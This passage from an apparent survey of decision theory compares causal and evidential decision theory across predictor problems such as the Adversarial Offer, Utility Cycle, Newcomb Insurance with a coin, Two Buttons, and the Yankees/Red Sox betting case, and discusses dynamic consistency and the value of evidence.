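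However, the seller's predictions have to be accurate for this buyer, given everything he knows when he chooses. The program's overall accuracy isn't enough, because a buyer who could run it on his own record would know which box was empty.

Neal (2026) makes this requirement explicit in a recent defence of CDT, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He defines a Newcomb's problem partly by the condition that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change how reliable it takes the forecast to be, given the act it chooses. He argues that statistical patterns in people's behaviour would already allow a predictor to run a Newcomb's problem in which EDT and CDT disagree. But he denies that anyone could set up Newcomb Insurance, the problem on which Spencer based Ahmed's Insurance, by such ordinary means, and he links this difficulty to the instability of the agent's deliberation.

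The Adversarial Offer is unstable too. As the buyer leans toward box 1, he becomes more confident that the seller left it empty, so box 2 looks better. The opposite happens as he leans toward box 2. If he goes back and forth and stops at an arbitrary moment, a forecast based on which box most people like at first sight may be no better than a guess in his case, even if the seller is right about 55% of buyers in general.

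This is a reasonable doubt about any particular seller, but it doesn't show that a causal agent can always avoid being predicted. Rock-paper-scissors players also have reason to second-guess themselves, and the program still wins more often than it loses. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can forecast its choice perfectly. Anyone who claims that CDT agents can always be unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT.

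Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the agent's thoughts, so an agent that is choosing can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. In Newcomb's problem, this gives even a causal agent a reason to one-box, because its choice may determine what goes into the box. This argument wouldn't settle the Adversarial Offer, though. An agent sure it would decline would think that both boxes were full and expect to gain by buying one, and an agent sure it would buy a particular box would expect to gain by switching to the other.

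### Tossing a coin

If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, he can use it to choose a box. Whichever box she forecast, he then has an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1, for an average gain of $0.50. If she forecast that he would buy neither, he gains $2 for certain.

But under CDT, the buyer has no reason to prefer the coin. The causal value of tossing it is the average of the two boxes' values, so it can't exceed the value of the better box. He will consider the coin only if he values the boxes equally, and even then he may break the tie predictably, for example by always taking the first box. The seller can also prevent a tie by adding a cent to box 1.

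Ahmed used a similar point against CDT in Dicing with Death, where an agent tries to avoid Death by going to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has almost certainly forecast which city the agent will choose and is waiting there. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin whose outcome even Death can't foresee. If survival is worth 10 units, the causal values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. CDT therefore never recommends paying, even though half of those who toss the coin survive and almost all of those who choose for themselves die.

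Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT by arguing that something must explain why Death can forecast human decisions almost perfectly but can't forecast a coin. Lu considers several explanations and concludes that once one of them is added to the story, the intuition in favour of the coin is no longer secure, so a causal decision theorist may reasonably reject it. This defence is less persuasive when the predictor is a seller who is right 55% of the time, because neither her modest success nor her failure to foresee a coin toss needs a special explanation.

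The seller can try to deter the buyer from tossing a coin, for example by leaving both boxes empty if she forecasts that he will decide at random. A coin-tosser would then lose his dollar. But a causal buyer who suspects that she expected him to use a coin will think both boxes are probably empty and won't buy, so the method doesn't guarantee her a profit.

A more reliable method is for the seller to watch the buyer and, if he takes out a coin, remove the money from the boxes before he pays. Tossing the coin now *causes* the loss, so under CDT he should not toss it, and he faces the original offer again. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting a random choice is less realistic than predicting a deliberate one, though a buyer who randomises in his head would be hard to catch.

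The seller can also make the money depend on how much the buyer randomises. In a variant from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), if the buyer takes an option with probability p, the predictor forecasts that option with probability p⁴. If the predictor forecasts one box, the seller puts $3 in the other. If it forecasts that the buyer will take neither, the seller puts $3 in a box picked at random. If it makes no forecast, both boxes stay empty. When the buyer tosses a fair coin to choose a box, the predictor has only a 1 in 16 chance of forecasting each one. Both boxes are therefore empty seven times in eight, and the buyer loses about 81 cents on average.

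Randomising can still help in this variant if the buyer mostly declines. If he buys a box about 4.6% of the time and splits these purchases evenly between the two boxes, the predictor usually forecasts that he will buy neither and puts $3 in one of them. He gains about 1.1 cents per offer on average, compared with nothing if he always declines.

### Agents with no stable choice

None of the three options in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure of taking box 1 thinks box 2 has at least a 75% chance of containing $3, so he expects to gain at least $1.25 by buying box 2 and to lose $0.25 by buying box 1. If he is sure of declining, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better than declining. A theory that permits only ratifiable options therefore rules out declining as well as buying either box.

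If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, tossing it to choose between the boxes is ratifiable and makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin would rather not buy, and he again has no ratifiable option. The only remaining way out is to randomise without the seller being able to predict that he will. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that someone who assumes this is always possible might as well deny that Newcomb-like problems can arise.

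In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that requires an agent's choice to maximise expected utility by the agent's beliefs at the time of choosing. A buyer who follows this version should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer expects to profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday.

Schwarz allows that the problem may have no rational solution if she can foresee it. He finds it intuitive that declining is better than buying, which would remove the difficulty, but he could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, paying the 20 cents makes sense for someone who expects that she would otherwise buy a box. Schwarz doesn't find this troubling, because CDT does not permit the purchase that the fee prevents.

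This answers the charge that CDT recommends a certain loss. But it leaves a predictable buyer without advice when declining seems obviously right, and a predictor with 55% accuracy is enough to create this problem. Declining isn't stable, so Schwarz can recommend it only by adding something to the requirement that a choice be stable.

### Judging each option by its worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another modification that keeps two-boxing. The buyer may lack the evidence to settle on a single set of probabilities for the boxes. He could consider several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the probabilities that are worst for it. If the worst case for each box is a 25% chance of containing the money, buying either one has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25, so he declines.

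The same rule recommends taking the envelope in the Frustrater, so an agent that expects to follow the rule will enter Room 2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent still takes both boxes, because this pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities.

A buyer who follows this rule also has a positive reason to toss a coin, which an orthodox causal buyer never has. Each box has a bad worst case, but the coin is worth at least $0.50 on every set of probabilities. An agent following the rule would also pay a small fee for the coin in Dicing with Death.

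The drawback is that the rule can also lead an agent to refuse bets when nobody has made a prediction. Suppose a stranger who has made no forecast puts $3 in one of two boxes and offers each box for $1. Someone with no idea which box the stranger favours might consider, for each box, a probability assignment on which that box is almost certainly empty, and so refuse to buy either box on its own. Buying both would gain $1 for certain, and some philosophers argue that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two such complementary bets. Defenders of the rule deny this. They also need to say which sets of probabilities the agent should consider, because a buyer who left out the unfavourable ones would go back to buying boxes.

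### Risk aversion

Perhaps the envelope in the Frustrater is attractive simply because it is safe. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, develops this reply using Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. The theory values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain count for less than they do in expected utility.

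Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor forecast the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Box A then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100. With r(p) = p², it is worth

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25,

compared with $50 for an agent that is neutral about risk. Box B is worth the same, so the agent takes the envelope. Solomon concludes that the Frustrater combines two old problems, unstable decisions and risk aversion. Causal decision theorists who think risk aversion is rational can accept that the agent should take the envelope, and those who think it irrational can dismiss the intuition as a mistake. He also thinks that the first group can answer Spencer, since an agent that expects to take the envelope values Room 2 at $40 and enters it.

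That last step works less well against a very reliable predictor. Suppose forecasts are 90% reliable, with errors divided evenly between the other two options. An agent that is sure of taking the envelope thinks that each box probably contains $50. It values a box at

50 × 0.95² + 50 × 0.05² = $45.25,

so it would rather take a box after all. Solomon finds that deliberation leads this agent to a state in which all three options look equally good and it expects to take the envelope about 85% of the time.

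Suppose the agent foresees this before choosing a room. It has a 13% chance of taking an empty box in Room 2, so its chance of getting at least $40 is about 87%. Since 0.87² is about 0.75, Room 2 is worth only about $30 to it, so it takes the $35 in Room 1 and still violates the Guaranteed Principle. With this degree of risk aversion, taking the envelope is a stable choice only if the predictor is less than about 77% reliable.

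The Adversarial Offer shows a similar limit. If the buyer gives each box a 50% chance of containing $3 and weights probabilities by r(p) = p², he values a purchase at −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −$0.25 and declines. But a seller who is 90% accurate can raise the prize to $5. The buyer then values a purchase at $0.25, so he buys and loses $0.50 on average. In this case, risk aversion raises the accuracy the seller needs to profit from just over 50% to just over 75%.

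Risk aversion also doesn't explain what seems wrong with buying a box. The seller expects to make about $250 from a thousand such sales at the original prices, so even a buyer who likes risk has reason to ask why the seller is so keen to sell. Solomon himself points out that risk aversion makes no difference in Dicing with Death, where the coin is as risky as going straight to either city.

### Valuing later acts like present ones

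The remaining reply changes how the agent evaluates its future choices. On Monday, or outside the two rooms, a standard causal agent values its later act as an observer would. Gerard Rothfus's 2022 plan-based version of CDT, which Solomon mentions, evaluates present and future acts in the same way, and it satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms.

If the agent outside the rooms already applies the causal values it will use inside, it values entering Room 2 and taking the better box at $50 or more, so it enters. On Spencer's figures, an observer would expect it to take a box and leave with $26, whereas an agent that paid to avoid the room would have left with $35. Similarly, a buyer who valued Tuesday's purchase at $0.50 on Monday would refuse to pay the 20 cents and then lose 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the related point that using CDT to evaluate whole policies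 avoids the Monday fee but still recommends buying a box when Tuesday's choice is the only one.

An agent that no longer pays to avoid the predicted choice is consistent over time but poorer on average. This suggests that the inconsistency resulted from a more basic problem with how CDT evaluates the boxes when the agent chooses.

Rothfus also showed that appraising present and future acts alike isn't enough to satisfy the Guaranteed Principle in every case. One way for it to fail is for the predictor to forecast the choice of room. Suppose Room 1 again contains $35. In Room 2 the agent can take either $40 or a ticket, which pays $100 if the predictor forecast that it would enter Room 2 and costs it $100 otherwise. The forecast is 90% reliable. Once inside, the agent values the ticket at

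0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $80,

so it would take the ticket and leave the $40.

While outside, an agent that expects to choose Room 1 assigns only a 10% chance to a forecast of Room 2, so it values entering and taking the ticket at −$80. If it considers only plans it expects to carry out, it can't count on the $40, and it chooses Room 1. The agent uses the same causal method for both acts, but entering the room would change its probabilities and make taking the ticket look like the best option.

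## Does choosing a whole plan differ from choosing step by step?

A driver can settle her whole route at home or pick a road at each junction. If her wishes don't change and she learns nothing unexpected on the way, both methods should give the same route. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz states this as the principle that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable. A plan is choosable if an agent that could settle all its acts at once could rationally pick the plan. It is implementable if the agent could rationally choose each of the plan's acts when the time came.

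Gallow uses a weaker principle about passing up a single option. Suppose an agent choosing among X, Y and Z may rationally pick something other than X. If it must instead either take X now or choose between Y and Z later, it may rationally pass X up. He also uses the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an irrelevant option to a menu can't make an impermissible choice permissible. A diner violates this principle in a story attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser. The diner is offered steak or chicken and asks for steak. When the waiter mentions that there is also fish, the diner says that in that case he'll have the chicken.

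Causal agents seem to behave like this diner in a problem that Gallow calls Utility Cycle.

### Three boxes in a circle

The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. The predictor has already forecast which one the agent will take. It left that box empty, put $100 in the next one (A comes after C), and put an invoice for $100 in the remaining one.

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
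| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Forecasts are 80% reliable, with errors split evenly between the other two boxes. Under EDT, each box is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $0, so an evidential agent is indifferent among them. A causal agent that thinks it is equally likely to take any of the three also values each at $0.

Now take C off the menu. There is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly forecast C. Box B pays $100 more than A if the forecast was A or B, and $200 less if it was C, so B's advantage over A is

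0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = $70.

The agent can't change this figure by favoring A or B, because the predictor has a 10% chance of forecasting C either way. By the same calculation, C is worth $70 more than B when A is missing, and A is worth $70 more than C when B is missing.

CDT therefore forbids each box when the only alternative is a certain other box. So if CDT permits any box on the full menu, it permits one that it would forbid on a shorter menu. The argument relies only on what Gallow calls Minimal CDT, the claim that an agent choosing between two options must take one if it would have the higher causal utility whichever option the agent chose. Versions of CDT that add a rule about ratifiable options or equilibria have the same problem.

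The principle about passing up an option also fails. Suppose the agent can take A now or choose between B and C later. It knows it would later take C, and A beats C, so it must take A. Now suppose instead that it can take B now or choose between A and C later. It knows it would later take A, and B beats A, so it must take B. But an agent choosing from all three at once can't be required to take both A and B.

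### Paying for a box that was free

Gallow shows how someone could make money from this. The agent names a box for an assistant to fetch. Before leaving, the assistant offers to fetch the next box instead for $60, and makes the third box unavailable. The predictor has forecast which box the assistant will finally fetch, and the agent knows from the start that the offer is coming.

Whichever box the agent names, the next one seems worth $70 more, so the agent pays $60 to switch. If it had named its final box at the beginning and refused to switch, it would have been $60 richer whatever the forecast was. The agent gains nothing on average from the boxes themselves, so it loses $60 per game.

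The assistant doesn't need a very good predictor. If forecasts are right with probability q and errors are split evenly, the next box seems worth 150q − 50 dollars more than the one the agent named. That difference is positive whenever q is above one third, the success rate of a random guess. At 55% reliability, the agent would pay up to $32.50 to switch.

The agent will also pay to change the order in which it sees the boxes. Suppose that if it pays nothing, it can take A or go on to choose between B and C. If it pays $60, it can take B or go on to choose between A and C. As before, it would take A in the first case and B in the second, so it is in effect choosing between A for free and B for $60. It pays, although it could have refused A and then taken B for free.

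Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem blame the predictor for their poverty, but Gallow grants that a causal agent can't blame the predictor for its losses here, because one of the three boxes always holds nothing, another $100 and the third a bill for $100. In the same situation, an agent that was indifferent between the boxes in each pair would never pay to switch and would break even.

### Does the third box change the choice?

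Gallow nevertheless accepts Minimal CDT's advice in Utility Cycle. He argues first that the advice doesn't violate the two principles, because they apply only when the smaller choice is really part of the larger one. A guest whose boss offers soda or beer might take soda to avoid looking like a drunkard, but take beer if the boss offers whiskey as well. The guest isn't irrational, because the offer of whiskey changes what taking a beer would signal.

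A natural test counts an added option as irrelevant if each existing option keeps the same payoff in every state, and each state keeps the same probability given each existing option. Box C passes this test, but the whiskey doesn't. Gallow considers also requiring that the agent's probabilities for its own acts stay the same. That would rescue CDT, but the principle would then apply to almost nothing, since an agent that might take C can't have the same probabilities for its acts once C is gone. Requiring the states to keep their overall probabilities would have the stranger result that deliberating about a decision replaces it with a different one, because these probabilities shift as the agent makes up its mind.

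Gallow proposes that a new option is relevant if it creates a cycle among the preferences that would be rational in choices between two options. When only A and B are available, the agent has reason only to prefer B. When C is also available, the agent has some reason to prefer A to B, because it is rational to prefer A to C and C to B. On this view, neither principle applies to Utility Cycle, and Gallow's own version of causal theory never violates them.

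Orthodox CDT still does. In his Fortunate Prediction, boxes F and F* each hold $50 if the predictor forecast that the agent would choose either of them, and box G holds $60 if it forecast G. Otherwise the boxes are empty. Forecasts are 80% reliable. An agent that considers itself equally likely to choose each box thinks there is a 60% chance that the predictor forecast F or F*, so it values F at $30 and G at $24. Without F*, that chance is 50%, and the agent values F at $25 and G at $30. Adding F*, a duplicate of F, therefore makes the agent prefer F to G, without creating a cycle.

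Gallow's proposal shows that a causal theory can be consistent with both principles, but it gives a critic little reason to accept the theory. Gallow can deny the same excuse to a diner who prefers steak to chicken, chicken to fish and fish to steak, because he counts only preferences that are rational between two options. But then the causal agent can use the excuse only if its preferences between two boxes are rational, and its willingness to pay $60 was supposed to cast doubt on that. Gallow himself says that no account of which choices are parts of others will change who loses the money.

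### One herder on the common

For the lost money, he relies on his comparison between an agent that can't bind itself and herders who ruin a shared pasture. The idea comes partly from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). In that paper's example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many, and otherwise she wants as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her. If her choices don't influence each other, she takes every piece and is expelled.

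Arntzenius and colleagues compare Eve to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about Eve's welfare. Each adviser is right to tell her to take the piece, but she is still expelled. They conclude that this happens because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, the advisers all want the same thing, as the stages of one person do.

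Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the defence. Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, but she would then have more options and so face a different problem. A theory's success in that problem doesn't excuse its failure in the original one. Meacham does accept a narrower defence, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding. This doesn't excuse standard decision theory in Eve's case, because some rules would let her stop taking pieces without binding herself. One such rule picks the acts she would have wanted to bind herself to at the start.

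It doesn't help the causal agent in Utility Cycle either. An agent can keep the $60 without binding itself, simply by refusing when the assistant makes the offer, as an evidential agent does. Eve's problem is more general, because an evidential agent that believes its choices are independent also eats the whole apple.

The comparison with a common pasture is also imperfect, because only one herder, the second stage, does the damage. Whichever box the agent names at the first stage, it pays to switch at the second, and nothing it does at the first stage can prevent this. A causal decision theorist can defend the second choice on its own. An agent that switches from A to B usually had a bill for $100 in A and nothing in B, so paying $60 probably saved it $100. This is the familiar defence of two-boxing, applied to the two boxes still on offer. Someone who accepts that defence can also accept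 the $60 payment, but anyone else will think the comparison with herders only redescribes the loss.

Gallow points out that causal decision theorists who accept the loss must also give up Ian Wells's argument that EDT is wrong because evidential agents end up predictably poorer in another sequence. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks such comparisons show little anyway, since for almost any two theories there are cases that favour each.

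### When more control brings a worse box

The agent in Utility Cycle would save $60 if it could settle its whole plan at the start. Schwarz describes a case in which the same ability would make an agent poorer.

Newcomb Insurance With A Coin is a variant of Ahmed's Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent may one-box, two-box or let a fair coin decide. The predictor infallibly foresees a deliberate choice but can't foresee the coin. Afterwards, as before, the agent must bet either that the forecast was right (to win $25 or lose $75) or that it was wrong (to win $75 or lose $25). The amounts for the coin are averages.

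| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet that the forecast was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet that the forecast was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet that it was wrong | $125 | $25 |

If an agent choosing a whole plan is sure it will one-box, it is sure that the forecast was one-boxing, so two-boxing and betting against the forecast looks best, at $175. If it is sure it will two-box, one-boxing and betting against the forecast looks best, at $75. So no plan with a deliberate choice of boxes is ratifiable. An agent that will toss the coin thinks the two forecasts equally likely. It values tossing and then betting against the forecast at $75, and no other plan is worth more, so this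 is the only plan it can rationally choose.

Now suppose the agent chooses one step at a time. After one-boxing, it is certain that the forecast was right and bets on that. An agent that has settled on one-boxing foresees this, so it expects $125 from one-boxing and only $25 from two-boxing, which makes one-boxing ratifiable. Two-boxing (worth $25) and the coin (worth $75) are also ratifiable. Schwarz's best-equilibrium version of CDT picks the most valuable ratifiable option, so the agent one-boxes and bets that the forecast was right, a plan it couldn't have chosen as a whole.

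In this example, an agent sure that the box is full would also expect $125 from tossing the coin and betting against the forecast, so any doubt about the predictor would make it prefer the coin. Raising the prize for a correct bet on accuracy from $25 to $30 fixes this if the predictor is more than about 95% reliable.

The agent does better with less control, even though it learns nothing between the stages except what it has just done. Schwarz's explanation is that the predictor is more likely to fill the opaque box for the step-by-step agent than for the planner. If the box is full, both agents average $125. If it is empty, the planner averages $25 and the step-by-step agent loses $75. The planner therefore does at least as well with any given box, but its box is full only half the time. The step-by-step agent's box is always full, because an agent that can't yet place its bet can settle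 on one-boxing.

Schwarz remarks that an agent that can bind its later choice shouldn't do so here. A causal agent would find this advice hard to follow, because once it was confident of a full box, binding itself to two-box and bet against the forecast would look worth $175. It would therefore be better off without the ability to bind itself.

The coin gives the planner a plan it can choose. Without the coin, an agent choosing among whole plans can only remain undecided, so there is no plan it could choose but fails to carry out. Schwarz argues that a mismatch between planning and acting isn't a fault in any case, because treating the agent's situation as a choice among plans assumes control over its later bet that the agent doesn't have.

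### Two Buttons

Best-equilibrium CDT can also abandon a plan halfway through. In Schwarz's Two Buttons, the agent can press one button and then, at a second stage, another. The agent is certain that the predictor has foreseen both choices, and the payoffs depend on whether the predictor forecast that the agent would press only the first button.

| | Forecast: first button only | Any other forecast |
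|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

Pressing both is the only plan the agent can rationally choose. If it were sure of pressing only the first button, it would be sure of the left column and would rather press neither. If it were sure of pressing only the second button or neither button, it would be sure of the right column and would rather press both.

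Suppose the agent has pressed the first button. If it settles on pressing the second, it expects $10 and would get nothing by stopping. If it settles on stopping, it expects $12 and would get no more than that by pressing. Both choices are therefore ratifiable. Permissive CDT, which accepts any ratifiable option, allows the agent to continue with its plan. Best-equilibrium CDT requires it to stop, because $12 is more than $10.

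A best-equilibrium agent might not reach that point. Before pressing anything, it foresees that pressing the first button would lead it to leave the second alone, which puts it in the left column. There, leaving the first button alone would pay $15 if it also left the second alone and $12 if it pressed the second. Pressing the first button therefore isn't ratifiable unless the agent is sure that it would press the second. Leaving the first button alone is ratifiable if the agent would trust the forecast whatever it did, but it earns nothing. A permissive agent can press both buttons and take the $10.

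### Which consistency principles hold?

Schwarz separates several principles that philosophers tend to discuss together as "dynamic consistency". He considers ideally rational agents with stable desires who make a finite sequence of choices and learn nothing relevant about the world between them.

| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can rationally carry out any choosable plan | Holds, given assumptions about later choices | Fails in Newcomb Insurance With A Coin |
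| The rest of a choosable plan stays choosable after the agent has carried out the earlier part | Holds | Fails in Two Buttons |

He rejects the simpler principle that if a plan has the highest causal expected utility at the start, each act in it must also have the highest when the agent comes to choose it. In the coin case, the plan to two-box and bet against the forecast has the highest value only for an agent that thinks it will probably one-box. If the agent then two-boxes, it no longer thinks so.

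Permissive CDT satisfies the principle about the rest of a plan because an agent who is sure of following a ratifiable plan judges it at least as good as every alternative, including plans that begin the same way and end differently. Supposing a different ending doesn't change what the agent has already done, so the original ending is still at least as good as the others when the agent reaches it.

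An agent that departs from its plan now may also act differently later, so Schwarz makes two further assumptions to show that the agent can carry out each act separately. The first is that the agent always knows what it would do after any present choice. The second is that if the agent is certain of one act now and another later, it is certain that the present act would lead to the later one. He thinks the first often holds but can fail when two later options are equally good, and he calls the second debatable.

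Such ties can keep an agent from carrying out a plan it could choose as a whole. Suppose leaving the plan would give the agent a choice between two further acts. There are two equally likely states of the world, and each act pays $10 in a different one and nothing otherwise. Leaving the plan for either act is worth $5. But if the agent would later pick, on a whim, whichever act pays, leaving without deciding between them is worth $10. A plan worth $7 could then be better than each alternative plan even though its first act is worse than simply leaving. Schwarz calls such cases bizarre, and shows that under his other assumptions they are the only ones in which permissive CDT can fail to carry out a choosable plan. In other cases, best-equilibrium CDT fails to do so only where control over the whole sequence is bad news about the agent's options, as it is with the coin.

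### Gallow's objection to Schwarz

In September 2021, Gallow answered Schwarz's blog post with the box-switching game from Utility Cycle, now with a perfectly reliable predictor. The agent names a box and then keeps it or pays $60 for the next one. Naming B and keeping it is $60 better than naming A and switching to B, so no plan that includes a switch is permissible. But at the second stage, the next box always pays $100 more than the one the agent named. Switching therefore gains $40 after the $60 fee, whether the agent expects to keep its box or switch, so it can't rationally carry out a plan to keep its box. Gallow suggested that CDT therefore violates even the weak requirement that there be at least one plan the agent may both choose and carry out.

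Schwarz replied by distinguishing choosing an act from merely performing it. Choosing an act means forming an intention, and an agent can rationally intend only a ratifiable act. An agent sure of naming A and keeping it believes that B holds $100, so it can't settle on that plan. It can't settle on naming and keeping B or C either, for the same reason. The agent must stay undecided until something other than a rational choice, perhaps an unconscious process, resolves the matter. Since no plan is choosable, the case isn't a counterexample to his principles about choosable plans.

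Schwarz added that the agent should keep its first box if the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end. All three forecasts are then equally likely, so the next box is worth no more on average than the first. He agreed that the agent must pay if the predictor can foresee how it will end.

He thought the objection came closer to succeeding if the agent could deliberately randomise at the first stage and then plan not to switch. He answered that the result of the randomising is news, and his principles exclude sequences in which relevant news arrives. He suggested that an agent shouldn't switch if it hadn't learned which box it drew, though it would switch after learning any of the three results. He found it worrying that this news should matter so much, and said he needed to work through the case more slowly.

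The news doesn't seem to explain why the agent pays. If the predictor foresaw the result, an agent about to keep its box can infer that the next one holds $100, whatever letter is on it. An agent about to switch can infer that its present box holds a bill. Either way, the agent can tell that switching is $40 better without knowing which box it drew. If the predictor couldn't foresee the result, the agent has no reason to switch even after learning it.

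Gallow also proposed counting an act as permissible if rational indecision might lead the agent to perform it. Schwarz accepted that the principle about the rest of a plan then appears to fail in Gallow's game. In his post on Psycho Insurance, the button-pressing case with a bet on the forecast, he reports a similar failure if the predictor can't foresee how indecision ends. He doesn't think this failure is serious, because CDT never implies in that case that the abandoned plan is the best one.

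His distinction between choosing and performing protects the principles by making them apply to fewer plans. But an agent whose indecision the predictor can foresee still pays $60 for a box it could have named at the start. Conflicts between planning and acting also aren't unique to CDT. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions about belief that make CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent do the same to every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

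## Does evidential decision theory do better over a sequence?

An evidential agent avoids the sure loss in Ahmed's Insurance, declines the Adversarial Offer without paying a fee, and keeps the first box it names in Utility Cycle. It can do badly when it can learn something about the forecast before it acts. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours one-boxing because that choice is evidence that the opaque box is full. Once the agent knows what the box holds, its choice provides no further evidence about the contents, and EDT recommends two-boxing. An agent that foresees this change may pay to avoid learning what the box holds.

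### Paying not to know

Gallow illustrates this with two boxes, L (for "less") and M (for "more"), of which the agent may take one. If a predictor forecast L, then L holds $100 and M holds $110. If it forecast M, then L is empty and M holds $10. Forecasts are 90% reliable, so EDT values L at $90 and M at

0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = $20.

The agent is choosing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who has looked inside both boxes. If he says what he saw, the agent will take M, which holds $10 more than L whatever he saw. But before hearing him, the agent values taking M at only $20. So if the organisers threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless the agent listens to him, it still refuses, because it expects to take L and leave him with $90 − $60 = $30 rather than $20.

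Whatever the forecast was, Oliver ends up $70 worse off than if the agent had listened and taken M. He gets $40 instead of $110, or owes $60 instead of getting $10. Gallow doubts that a rational agent acting only for Oliver's benefit would do this. An evidentialist can answer that Oliver averages $30 with agents who refuse to listen and $20 with agents who listen, because the boxes are usually better stocked for those who refuse. So the case shows that evidentialists treat information oddly, but not that EDT makes anyone poorer.

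That attitude conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the evidence is free or nearly free. It also conflicts with a principle that Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls Desire Reflection, which says roughly that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. Arntzenius argues that EDT violates this principle and CDT doesn't. But CDT also has difficulty with free evidence. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) explains in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that both theories may forbid an agent to gather such evidence when gathering it is a symptom of something the agent can't influence.

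Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, describes a student who ought to study for tomorrow's test but doesn't want to. The student seems unable to do anything today that would make it right not to study, yet Wells argues that if EDT is true, such manoeuvres are possible and sometimes advisable. Keeping Oliver quiet looks like one of them, since it makes L the box that EDT recommends.

### When both boxes are transparent

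The sums are larger with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, lets the agent look into the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. With a 90% reliable predictor, an evidential agent expects $900,000 if it doesn't look, because it will then one-box. If it looks, it will two-box whatever it sees, and it expects

0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000.

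It will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look.

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can't avoid seeing the money. Before seeing it, the evidential agent would pay the same amount to bind itself to one-boxing, provided the forecast is just as reliable for agents who are bound. It would pay even if the predictor had already made the forecast, when a causal agent would pay nothing. Once it sees the boxes, the evidential agent would pay up to $1,000 to escape the contract, because taking the second box would bring another $1,000 whether the million is there or not.

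Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that evidential and causal agents who cannot commit in advance will all take both boxes and tend to end up poor. Someone who saw what was in the boxes and still took only one would usually leave with a million.

Wells doesn't count this against EDT. In his version, evidential agents who pay a modest fee still finish far richer than causal agents. People who look and then one-box finish richer than either group, but Wells thinks they choose badly, since some knowingly take an empty box and leave $1,000 behind. He thinks they do well because the predictor usually fills the box for people like them.

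### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius offers an example in which causal agents are supposed to get richer than evidential ones. The Yankees and the Red Sox play each other every day, and the Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each game, the agent must bet on one team. In Schwarz's version, from his blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, a bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before the agent bets, an infallible forecaster tells the agent whether it will win its bet, without naming a team.

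| | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | $2 | −$1 |

After either announcement, EDT values the Red Sox bet at $1 more. An evidential agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every day and averages

0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70.

Betting on the Yankees every day, as Arntzenius expects a causal agent to do, averages

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70.

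After 100 games, the evidential agent should be about $70 down and the other about $70 up.

The Red Sox bet is better in both columns but worse on average because people who make it hear "you will win" less often. Someone who always backs the Red Sox hears it before one game in ten, compared with nine in ten for someone who always backs the Yankees.

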